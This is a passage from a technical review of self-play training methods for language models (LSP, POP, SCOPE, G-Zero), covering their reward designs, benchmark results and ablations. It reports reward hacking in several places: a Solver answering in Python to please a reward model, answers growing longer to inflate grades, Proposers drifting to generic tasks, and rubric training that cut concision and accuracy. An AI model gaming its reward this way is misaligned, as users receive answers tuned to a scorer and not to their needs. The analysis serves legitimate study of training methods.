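The penalty does much less against requests that are fluent but impossible. Kuba and colleagues include three tasks from different points in training. After 500 iterations, the Proposer generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to project-based learning. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters on a single 12-liter scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's response included a warning that the submarine might be impossible, but it still gave a design and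 stated that the pressure at 100 meters is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. If every answer to such a task is confident but made up, training on the scores teaches the model to produce the made-up answers that the reward model scores highest.

The mean score is also a flawed measure of difficulty. A reward model's training usually depends only on the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt, so training would not correct a model that scored every answer to one prompt 10 points too high. This error would not change the Solver's advantages. But the Proposer's reward compares mean scores across tasks, so a task can look hard just because the reward model gives low scores to that kind of request. Scores probably carry some information about difficulty, but this training doesn't guarantee it.

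In some of the experiments, self-play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". They describe runs with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, in which the Solver often learned to answer most queries in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. This is reward hacking, and presumably the reward model gave high scores to anything that looked like code. The habit would also be hard to unlearn, because once all the sampled answers to a request for a condolence letter are Python scripts, comparing them with one another can't favor an ordinary letter.

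### A quality score for both players

To fix the game, Kuba and colleagues added a second score. The frozen reference model reads each task and answer and awards up to seven points, using a prompt that closely resembles the additive one from Yuan and colleagues. Two points are for the task, one if it is clear what the user wants and one if the instruction is specific and well structured. The other five are for the answer. Three closely follow the earlier prompt's points for coverage, usefulness and clarity. The last two are for answers that this user will be able to understand and will probably like in form and style.

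This is a self-judged reward, but the judge is a frozen copy, so it can neither improve during training nor drift the way the judge in Self-Rewarding Language Models could. It is also small, at 3 billion parameters, and in the CREAM experiments even models of about 7 billion parameters judged answers poorly when they wrote out their judgments. The judge's task in LSP is much easier, however, because the reward model still makes most of the distinctions between good answers and better ones. The quality score mainly has to identify plainly unsuitable answers, such as a Python script in response to a request for a letter of condolence.

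The Solver's reward for each answer becomes the reward model's score plus the quality score. If *V* is the mean of the first score for a task and *V*<sub>Q</sub> is the mean of the second, the two players' average rewards are

$$\text{Solver: } V + V_Q \qquad\qquad \text{Proposer: } -V + V_Q.$$

These add up to 2*V*<sub>Q</sub>, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The players still compete over the reward model's score, but both gain when the exchange is sensible.

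In the example above, suppose the letters have an average quality score of 6 and the toasts 5. The Proposer's reward is then −7 + 6 = −1 for the letter and −3 + 5 = 2 for the toast, so training still pushes it toward the harder task. If the toast is replaced with a garbled request whose answers also average 3 from the reward model but only 1 for quality, the reward for that request is −3 + 1 = −2. This is lower than the reward for the letter, so training no longer favors the garbled request.

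The new reward has a side effect that Kuba and colleagues do not discuss. The Proposer now earns most when the reward model scores the answers low and the reference model scores them high. If the two models agreed perfectly and used the same scale, their scores would cancel out, and the Proposer would earn nothing extra for a difficult task. How close LSP comes to this depends on the scales. The quality score runs from 0 to 7, while the reward model's score has no fixed range, and the formula simply adds them. Rewarding disagreement may still be useful, since it could lead to tasks where the Solver's answers are sound but unpolished, but it could equally lead to tasks where one of the models scores the answers incorrectly.

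With the quality score in place, Kuba and colleagues found that training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". The published example tasks stop at 1,500 iterations.

### Results on AlpacaEval

The September 2025 experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been post-trained. For comparison, Kuba and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on the prompts from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset. An OpenAI model had generated those prompts from a small set of human-written examples, so the experiments compare a fixed set of machine-written tasks with an adaptive one. All the methods used the same reward model, which makes this a fair test of whether a model can do without a ready-made set of prompts.

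GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Llama model:

| Starting point | Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | GRPO on Alpaca prompts | 40.9% |
| Original model | LSP-Zero | 40.1% |
| Original model | LSP | 40.6% |
| GRPO-trained model | LSP-Zero | 40.0% |
| GRPO-trained model | LSP | 43.1% |

These comparisons can end in a tie, so the break-even win rate is below 50%. Kuba and colleagues assume that the original model would win, tie and lose against itself equally often, which puts break-even at one third. By that standard, LSP's 40.6% win rate is a gain of about seven percentage points.

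The assumption matters because the paper reports wins but not ties or losses. If a third of LSP's comparisons were ties, it lost about 26% of the comparisons and clearly improved. If only a tenth were ties, it lost 49%, more than it won. An even three-way split is also an odd assumption here, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time. Two copies of the original model should therefore tie nearly always. The win rates are more useful for comparing the trained models with one another than for measuring how far any of them surpassed the original.

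Among the three models trained from the original Llama, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about six of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Kuba and colleagues conclude that LSP is more effective than LSP-Zero, but a difference of half a point can't support that. The results do show that the model's own tasks were about as useful as Alpaca's.

The second experiment, which started from the GRPO-trained model, gives better evidence that the quality score helps. LSP raised the win rate by 2.2 points, while LSP-Zero lowered it by 0.9. But the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points, and the experiment had no control model trained for longer on Alpaca's prompts, so some of LSP's gain could come from the extra training.

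Most of that gain also came from one part of the benchmark. AlpacaEval combines several collections of instructions, including Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended, conversational questions that makes up a tenth of the benchmark. On Vicuna, the GRPO-trained model won 28.7% of comparisons. Training that model further with LSP-Zero raised this to 36.3%, while training it further with LSP raised it to 46.3%, an increase from 23 wins to 37. If the overall score counts every instruction equally, LSP gained about 18 wins across the benchmark, and 14 of them were on Vicuna.

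LSP did worse than the GRPO-trained model on some other collections, including Koala, which consists of the kind of queries people type into chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because LSP steers the Proposer toward structured, orderly tasks, so it rarely writes queries like Koala's. They also attribute the gain on Vicuna to the Proposer's tasks, which resemble Vicuna's questions.

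The quality score may well contribute to this. The Proposer's prompt allows noisy inputs, but the scoring prompt gives a point for an instruction that is "clear, specific, and well-structured". A request such as "my essay is bad pls help" would probably lose that point, although real users often write like this and a good assistant has to handle it. The score would then discourage ordinary messy requests as well as nonsense. Kuba and colleagues want future work to make the tasks more varied without lowering their quality.

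The 2026 version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds mathematics and coding benchmarks. In its abstract, the researchers conclude that self-play alone can effectively improve pretrained models, whereas in the first version they claimed it could do so more effectively than training on data. The more modest claim fits the AlpacaEval results better, because LSP beat GRPO only when it started from the model already trained with GRPO.

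### The data behind "data-free"

Kuba and colleagues write that their model encounters data only during evaluation. This is true of prompts, but the main reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that *J-Zero* (2026) also uses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained these models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million that they gathered from more than 40 public sources.

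The selection had two stages. The first combined human and machine labels in a loop:

1. Human annotators label a "gold" set of pairs under a strict protocol. They can consult search engines and language models, but they have to make the final judgment themselves.
2. A reward model trains on a "silver" set, which language models have labelled, and the gold set shows where it goes wrong.
3. A search finds new pairs that resemble its mistakes. A wrong prediction brings in up to eight similar pairs, while a correct one made with 90% confidence brings in at most one.
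4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled examples in front of them, and these pairs join the silver set.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage applied the results to tens of millions more pairs without further human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage, a second reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and a group of language models to choose which pairs to keep and which to relabel.

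The reward model used in LSP has 3 billion parameters and is built on Llama 3.2, like the Solver. It is no larger than the model it trains, so any advantage it has in judging answers comes mainly from its preference data. It averaged 77.1 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o. It scored 69.1 on a test of human preferences, so its judgments still differ from people's fairly often. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model's judgments limits how good an LSP model can become.

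The choice of reward model mattered a great deal. The researchers used the OpenAssistant reward model for much of the method's development, and the Python habit appeared with it. With every method they tried, training with this reward model raised the reward without raising AlpacaEval scores, so self-written tasks can't be the whole explanation. The OpenAssistant model predicted GPT-4o's preferences poorly, whereas the researchers found Skywork-Reward-V2 "very reliable".

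Kuba and colleagues learned which reward model to trust by checking AlpacaEval, the same benchmark on which they report their results. A developer without such a benchmark would have had trouble choosing. Reward-model test scores are only a partial substitute. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, did not consistently do better on seven newer tests than those scoring about 80.

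## Rubrics written from documents: POP and SCOPE

Language Self-Play still depended on a reward model trained on preference data. POP (April 2026) and SCOPE (May 2026) don't use one. The model's own judgment supplies the reward, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models, but in POP and SCOPE that judgment draws on a document that the Solver doesn't see.

Both systems start with ordinary text, such as a medical article or a Wikipedia page. The model reads the text, writes a task about it, and then writes a rubric for the task while it can still see the text. The Solver sees only the task. Suppose the text is a report on a ferry disaster, and the task is to explain why the ferry sank. The Solver has to remember the causes or search for them, while the Judge only has to check whether the answer mentions the open bow door, because the rubric lists it. This makes grading easier than answering, and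 Song and colleagues found that self-improvement depends on that gap.

A source document makes a judge much more accurate on factual questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on text with known errors. They scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge did not make up for a missing source. In one case, an assistant answered that it could not determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of the passages it had been given stated a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it spotted the error once it could read the passages.

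### Why self-play may need outside information

In many self-play loops, the same model produces the tasks, answers and judgments. The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such loops stall because they generate more data without giving the model more to learn. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* applies the theorem to synthetic data and concludes that, in a loop with no outside signal, information about the task can only decrease. It counts verifiers, environments and rubrics as outside signals, though a rubric that the model writes from memory would hardly qualify.

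Taken alone, the theorem seems to prove too much, since models do improve for a few rounds on their own judgments. Liu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing information that a particular learner can use from information that looks like noise to it. Let *X* be the data that the loop produces, and consider every model *P* that fits a fixed budget of parameters and computation. The best one minimizes

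$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where |*P*| is the length of the model's description and the second term measures how badly it predicts the data. For the best model, the first term is the learnable information, meaning the patterns worth storing, and the second is whatever still looks random. A thousand programs that return their input unchanged score low on both terms. A thousand random strings score low on the first and high on the second. Useful training data has a lot of structure that the model hasn't absorbed yet but could.

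A closed loop can produce such data when a problem is easier to pose than to solve. For instance, a Proposer could quickly multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are very hard to recover from the product but which it already knows. Choosing a topic for a poem does take less work than writing the poem, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry is similar. But the topic, unlike the primes, doesn't provide an answer to check against, so it doesn't help the Judge decide which poem is good.

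Liu and colleagues estimated learnable information during self-play on the coding tasks from Absolute Zero and found that it fluctuated sharply instead of rising. This evidence is limited because the measure is new and the experiments are small, and they describe the experiments as diagnostic. As remedies, they call for tasks and judgments that improve along with the Solver, models whose capacity grows, and an active search for outside information. They acknowledge that their approach currently applies only where checking is easy.

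POP and SCOPE apply the third remedy in areas where checking is hard. A document can bring in outside information, but Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed collection isn't enough, because the loop ends up training on the same material repeatedly. They suggest having the Proposer look for documents that match what the Solver currently gets wrong. The text may also not be new to the model, as with SCOPE, which uses Wikipedia, a source its models almost certainly saw in pretraining. In that case, the document mostly adds precision by supplying names, dates and amounts that the model has seen but can't reliably recall.

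### POP: a rubric for each task

Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, point out that earlier systems with rubric rewards relied on people or stronger models to write the rubrics or grade the answers. In POP, a single model does everything, in four steps:

1. The model reads up to 1,024 words of a document and writes a task and a reference answer.
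2. Without the document, it writes 32 answers to the task.
3. With the document, the reference answer and up to ten of the 32 answers in view, it writes a rubric of at most five criteria. Each has a weight and, where possible, a correct answer taken from the document. The prompt asks for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones.
4. It grades every answer against the rubric, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion.

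If criterion *k* has weight *w*<sub>k</sub> and an answer earns *s*<sub>k</sub> on it, the answer's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

One published example starts from a paper about bacterial enzymes that break down a modified building block of RNA. The task asks which enzymes could do this in humans and how to test them. Here are the grades for the best and worst answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Best answer | Worst answer |
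|---|---|---|---|
| Names the four enzymes in the paper | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Proposes a full experiment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Relates it to clinical use | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

These two answers become a preference pair for DPO. The ranking is probably right, but the best answer names none of the four enzymes. It names three others, and only the one from *E. coli* has any support in the paper. Training on this pair therefore makes the model more likely to give a mostly wrong list with confidence. The task is also flawed, because it asks for an answer "given the context of the paper", which the Solver isn't given. POP checks the format of tasks but has no equivalent of the executor's check that they make sense.

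POP discards pairs with equal scores. It also discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that training doesn't simply teach the model to write more. The Proposer gets no reward, and the process runs once instead of in repeated rounds.

Showing the rubric writer a reference answer may be a mistake on tasks with many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a correct reference summary as well as the article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. The harm may be smaller in POP because its grader is given only the rubric, not the reference.

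### What POP improved

Huang and colleagues ran POP separately for three kinds of task, using medical articles for healthcare questions, book descriptions for creative writing and web pages for general instructions. They used both the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B and the instruct version, which had already been through post-training. HealthBench scores are for a sample of 500 conversations.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base with POP | Instruct model | Instruct with POP |
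|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

The gains are modest but appear on every test, including IFEval, which doesn't use a judge. They also don't come just from training on more text. When Huang and colleagues continued the instruct model's pre-training on the same documents, its HealthBench score fell to 39.3 and its Arena-Hard score to 47.3. Training it to imitate the reference answers also lowered both scores. The results are less clear for the base model, because imitating the reference answers raised its IFEval score to 37.5, slightly more than POP did.

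The evidence that the hidden document improved the grading is weaker. With the base model on HealthBench, removing the document from the rubric writer's prompt lowered the score from 29.6 to about 29, a drop smaller than the standard error of 0.75. Also removing it from the task writer's prompt lowered the score further. The document may therefore help mainly by making the tasks better and more varied.

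Huang and colleagues also checked POP's rankings by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write its own rubrics for the healthcare tasks and score the same answers. It ranked POP's preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one in 85.1% of pairs, or 82.0% when POP's rubric writer had no document. Over all the answers to a task, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34. POP's scoring seems good enough to tell the best answer from the worst but not to put the rest in order. Training on randomly chosen pairs gave worse results.

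Agreement was a little lower with criteria that people had written. POP's model answered real HealthBench questions and graded the answers, both without a document. GPT-4o-mini then graded the same answers using the physicians' rubrics and agreed with 79.1% of the pairs.

The model also graded more leniently than GPT-4o-mini, scoring 56% of answers higher and only 23% lower with the same rubrics. DPO depends only on which answer scores higher, so this leniency does little harm unless good and mediocre answers both get the maximum score.

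### SCOPE: tasks that adapt to the Solver

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains the Proposer, which POP does not. It starts with three copies of one post-trained model. The Proposer (the paper's "Challenger") and the Solver train in turn with GRPO, while the Judge stays frozen. The Proposer reads a Wikipedia page, searches for related pages, and writes a question-answering, summary, planning or formal writing task. The Solver can also search Wikipedia, but it isn't told which pages the Proposer and the Judge have read.

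The Judge first checks each task with two quality gates. One gate tests whether a reader could identify the people, places or works it mentions. "John Smith" alone fails, but "John Smith's role in the Jamestown colony" passes. The other gate tests whether the task is related to the source page, and it rejects generic tasks that would fit any page. If a task passes both, the Judge uses the documents to write three to five criteria and marks whether each answer meets each one.

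The Proposer's reward depends on the Solver's mean score *g* over eight answers:

$$1 - 2\left|g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

Suppose a rubric has four criteria, so eight answers can meet at most 32 in total. If they meet 16, the mean score is one half and the Proposer earns the full reward of 1. If they meet 24, it earns 0.5, and if they meet all 32 or none, it earns 0. This is R-Zero's formula with rubric scores in place of votes. Rubric scores make the formula usable for open-ended tasks such as summarization, where an answer can be partly right.

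Kwan and colleagues chose a target mean of one half because GRPO learns from differences between scores, and scores can vary most when their mean is in the middle of the range. But a mean of one half doesn't guarantee that the scores differ. If all eight answers meet the same two of four criteria, the Proposer earns the full reward even though GRPO has no differences to learn from.

The trained Proposer then writes tasks for the Solver. SCOPE keeps those that pass the gates and have a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8. The Solver's reward is its rubric score times a length factor, plus small bonuses for correct format and for searching. For an answer of *n* tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), the length factor is

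$$L(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le 1024 \\ 0.05 + 0.475\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{\pi (n - 1024)}{1024}\right) & 1024 < n < 2048 \\ 0.05 & n \ge 2048. \end{cases}$$

The factor is 0.525 at 1,536 tokens, so an answer of that length with a rubric score of 0.8 gets 0.42, which is less than a 1,000-token answer with a rubric score of 0.5 gets.

### How SCOPE compares with curated prompts

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three rounds. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics from stronger models, using the same frozen Judge to grade the answers. GPT-5.4-mini graded the models' answers on eight open-ended benchmarks, and the table gives the average scores.

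| Model | Untrained | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Gain from SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 10.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 5.4 |

SCOPE matched training on curated prompts on average, even though it writes its own tasks and rubrics. Part of its gain over the untrained models probably comes from learning to use the search tool, since Kwan and colleagues note that the models only learned the search format during the first round. Training on curated prompts presumably teaches the same skill, so comparing SCOPE with that method is fairer than comparing it with the untrained models.

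The gains were largest on tasks that resemble the training tasks. Scores rose by an average of 11.1 points on research and scholarly questions, 8.4 on planning, 4.3 on creative writing, and 3.0 on general help for users. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 45.7 to 46.1.

SCOPE also improved scores on seven sets of short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points, slightly more than the curated prompts did. This is the best evidence that the models became more accurate, because these questions have known answers. However, the questions are still close to the training material, since many come from Wikipedia, which the models could search.

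The creative writing result is more surprising, because SCOPE trains on essays and reports but not on fiction. SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's score on the creative part of Arena-Hard from 24.9 to 28.4, while training on the curated prompts lowered it to 21.0. Kwan and colleagues think that SCOPE builds a general skill at putting material together. Without the formal writing tasks, however, the score fell to 20.3, below the untrained model's 24.9.

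### What failed without the safeguards

Kwan and colleagues removed parts of SCOPE one at a time and trained Qwen3-8B for the same three rounds:

| Version | Average after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Proposer frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No training | 37.7 |
| No quality gates | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the gates, the Proposer learned to write generic tasks that had little to do with the source page. Its reward allowed this because it depends only on the Solver's mean score, and a vague task can produce a middling score as easily as a good one. The tasks also became more alike. SCOPE loses the advantage it was built on when tasks don't depend on the page, because the Judge then has little in the page to check against.

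Without the length penalty, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, because graders tend to score longer answers higher. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and both must fit within a fixed limit, so the Solver shortened its reasoning to make room for a longer answer. Eventually training collapsed. A yes-or-no rubric doesn't prevent this, since an answer that covers more points is more likely to address each criterion.

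Both versions kept pace with full SCOPE for two rounds and fell behind in the third, so a two-round experiment would have made the safeguards look unnecessary. This is a reason to be cautious about POP, which Huang and colleagues ran only once, with a simpler length filter and no quality gates.

Freezing the Proposer caused a less severe failure. After the first round, the Solver gained only 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 in full SCOPE. Its mean rubric score in training rose to 0.71, so the tasks had become too easy, whereas in full SCOPE the mean stayed close to 0.5. Training the Proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, where the executor ensured that every task had a definite answer.

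This test doesn't show that the difficulty reward in particular is necessary, because freezing the Proposer stops it from learning anything. *Dr. Free* (2026), a paper on search agents, also gives source documents only to the Proposer, and its subtitle begins "You Don't Need Difficulty Rewards". Its questions have known answers, though, unlike SCOPE's.

Qwen3-8B kept improving when Kwan and colleagues extended the training to six rounds, reaching an average of 44.8, but the gain per round shrank from about 2 points at the start to 0.4 at the end. One possible reason is that the Judge is frozen. *J-Zero* argues that a frozen Judge can only push the Solver toward preferences the Judge already has, so training stops helping once the Solver satisfies every distinction the Judge can draw. SCOPE's Proposer can find harder documents, but the Judge doesn't get better at writing rubrics from them.

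### Writing the rubric matters more than grading with it

The Judge writes rubrics and grades with them. Kwan and colleagues tested the two jobs separately, replacing the 8-billion-parameter model in one job with a smaller or larger one for one round of Solver training. Varying the grader's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters changed the average benchmark score by only 0.7 points. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the score by 2.8 points and a 32-billion-parameter one raised it by 0.5.

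A likely reason is that the rubrics differ in how specific they are. One task was to summarize a businessman's plan for a basketball arena in Bellevue, Washington. The smallest model wrote criteria such as "Identifies key events and motivations of Tuckman's initiative", which almost any answer on the topic would meet. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria required answers to include the $150 million cost, the 2001 proposal and the $125,000 purchase of a team in 2003. In SCOPE, the grader sees the rubric but not the document, so whatever the rubric leaves out can't affect the reward. Once the rubric lists specific facts, even a small model can check for them.

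In POP, by contrast, grading seems to matter slightly more than writing the rubrics. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the rubrics in place of Qwen, agreement with GPT-4o-mini's own rankings rose from 85.1% to 90.2%. Having it do the grading instead raised agreement to 93.1%. But this experiment didn't measure the quality of the trained model. When GPT-4o-mini did both jobs for training, the resulting model scored about the same on HealthBench as one trained with POP's own judgments. POP uses only the best and worst answers, which the weaker Judge already ranks fairly well, whereas SCOPE uses the score of every answer, so a vague rubric can do more damage there.

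If the rubric is the weak point, an obvious next step is to train the model that writes it. *GenRubric* (2026) does this without human labels for the questions it trains on. It treats a rubric as good if an answer based on it also scores well under the model's other rubrics for the same question. This training brought grades closer to those from expert-written rubrics. However, the method relies on agreement between rubrics from one model, and those rubrics could all leave out the same thing.

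### What a document cannot settle

Omissions from a rubric are a serious problem because training improves the model on whatever the rubric covers, sometimes at the expense of the rest. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with existing rubrics and a strong grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4% when not given them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete but 2.9 points less concise and 0.9 points less factually correct.

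About 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. SCOPE has the same weakness, since its prompt specifies only "positive rubrics", each beginning with a verb such as "Identifies" or "Provides". An answer that gives the arena's cost correctly and then invents a lawsuit loses no points for the invention. The length penalty limits how much a model can add, and the better scores on factual questions suggest that SCOPE did not make its models less accurate overall. But some of its largest gains were on benchmarks that also use rubrics, such as ResearchQA, where Qwen3-8B rose from 40.0 to 53.7. Those scores might not reflect a loss of concision or relevance.

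A more careful rubric writer could add criteria against false claims, and the document would help check those claims. Criteria that depend on taste and have no correct answer are harder to write. For these, POP's prompt just tells the model to use the document when describing what a good answer looks like. One published example uses the description of a biography of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., who fought in both world wars. The task is to write a scene in which he asks General Omar Bradley to let him serve again. The rubric requires persuasive leadership, respectful dialogue, character development, a "realistic and feasible plan" and a coherent structure of exactly 1,000 words.

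The description supplied Roosevelt's age, his bad leg and his famous father, but nothing about what makes a scene worth reading. The model had to rely on its own preferences for that, and some of the criteria it wrote are better suited to a staffing memo than to a story. The grading was also poor, since the preferred story got full marks on every criterion, including length, despite having only about 720 words.

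A personal request such as "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died" would probably fail both of SCOPE's quality gates, because it names nobody and could go with almost any document. The gates keep the Proposer from drifting, but they also exclude a large share of what people ask chatbots to write. If the task came with the father's obituary, a rubric could check that the letter has his name right and mentions his years as a ferry pilot. But a grader could not tell from the obituary whether a joke about his parking would comfort the family or hurt them.

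Advice often depends on values in the same way. For the nurse who is thinking of becoming a teacher, a document could establish what teachers earn and how long the training takes, but not how much income is worth giving up for more time with one's children. If the Judge writes a criterion that rewards putting financial security first, that preference comes from the model or the document's author, and training will reinforce it.

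Kwan and colleagues warn that the Proposer could write tasks that repeat stereotypes or medical misinformation from the source text, and that training on them over several rounds could entrench the problem. The quality gates check whether a task is clear and relevant, but not whether it is harmful or biased. Kwan and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a system add a separate safety filter for tasks and monitor for harmful topics during training.

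## Rewards that avoid a quality score: G-Zero and SpyRL

In POP and SCOPE, a model still grades every answer. Two other systems try to do without the grade. G-Zero (May 2026) measures how much a hint changes what the Solver would write. SpyRL (July 2026) turns the task into a party game with a known answer. Five players do the same task, one of them with part of the input missing, and everyone guesses which player that was. G-Zero and SpyRL both argue that a judge passes on its biases and limits how far a model can improve, and that their rewards avoid both problems.

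### How a hint becomes a reward

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the Proposer, writes a request and a short hint on how to answer it well. If the request is for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died, the hint might be "Open with a specific memory of his father."

The Solver (the paper's "Generator") first answers without the hint. The system then calculates how likely the Solver would have been to write the same answer with the hint in view. For a request *q*, a hint *h* and an unaided answer made of tokens *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub>, the hint's score is

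$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big],$$

where π is the Solver and *a*<sub><t</sub> stands for the tokens before *a*<sub>t</sub>. The score is positive when the hint makes the unaided answer less likely. Suppose the unaided letter begins "I am so sorry", and take only those four tokens:

| Token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Difference in logs |
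|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| am | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| so | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| sorry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The average is 0.23. Scores for whole answers are much smaller, because a hint hardly affects most tokens. Huang and colleagues publish two hints with their scores, which are 0.056 and 0.031. Even at a score of 0.05, a hint makes a 300-token answer about three million times less likely as a whole.

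Huang and colleagues expect a high score only when the request is hard for the Solver and the hint supplies something the Solver lacked. If the request is easy, the Solver already knows what the hint would add, and if the hint is vague, it changes little. If they are right, the Proposer can find the Solver's weak spots without measuring its success rate.

The Proposer trains with GRPO on this score minus two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200. The second is the share of the batch that closely resembles the request. If a quarter of the batch is similar, each of those requests loses 0.25, which is several times the score for a good hint.

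"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that G-Zero uses no ready-made training prompts. People still chose what the model practises, because the Proposer's instructions list the kinds of task to write, including emails and stories, explanations, career and travel advice, coding, and role-play, and limit mathematics and logic to about one request in six. The instructions also include two complete examples that show the model what helpful advice looks like. In one, the request is for a resignation email, and the hint recommends thanking the manager for specific experiences and keeping the reason for leaving brief.

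### Learning to answer without the hint

After the Proposer is trained, the Solver answers each of roughly 2,000 new requests twice, once with the hint and once without. The two answers form a preference pair, with the hinted answer always preferred. DPO then trains the Solver to favor that answer when it sees only the request. The aim is for the Solver to apply the advice without the hint.

The Solver trains only on pairs whose hint scores fall in the lower half, even though the Proposer has just trained to raise those scores. Huang and colleagues argue that pairs of similar answers should teach finer distinctions, because the model can tell very different answers apart by something superficial. A high score also suggests that the hinted answer is very unlike what the Solver would write unaided, and pushing the model that far from its reference can make training unstable. They also suspect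 that some high-scoring hints give away the answer.

Neither reason is fully convincing. A small change in probability doesn't guarantee a small improvement in quality, or any improvement. When two answers are about equally good, a rule that always prefers one of them chooses almost at random, which is the problem CREAM tried to fix. Huang and colleagues accept that pairs with scores near zero add some noise of this kind. The stability argument is weak because the score measures how the hint changes the probability of the unaided answer, not how unlikely the hinted answer is without the hint. Measuring that would require running the same comparison on the hinted answer.

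The experiments are inconclusive. After one round of training, Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model without post-training, averaged 34.96 across all tests with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half. It averaged 33.95 before that round. These results come from single runs, and Huang and colleagues describe the differences as modest.

Other filters remove pairs whose hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the unaided one, very repetitive, or shorter than 100 characters. About 730 pairs remained in Qwen's first round.

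Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealized version of G-Zero. If *J* is the true quality of a model's answers, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then for some round *t*,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t) \le \tilde{O}\big(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\eta}\big).$$

Here π* is the best model this kind of training could reach, ε is an error that shrinks as the number of pairs grows, η measures the harm done by wrong labels, and the Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors. More data can't reduce η. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that the hinted answer is better than the unaided one in most of the retained pairs. It allows some wrong labels, provided they don't cluster where data is sparse. It also assumes the Proposer's requests cover the tasks that matter. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that one of the rounds is good, and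 without a verifier a developer would have trouble telling which.

### What G-Zero improved

The table shows results before training and after two rounds. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems in each test.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | IFEval (mean of four scores) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (mean) | Average of all seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.94 | 52.8 | 8.8 | 33.95 |
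| With G-Zero | 8.47 | 54.0 | 11.8 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.12 | 67.2 | 3.2 | 42.77 |
| With G-Zero | 27.86 | 68.0 | 3.7 | 43.90 |

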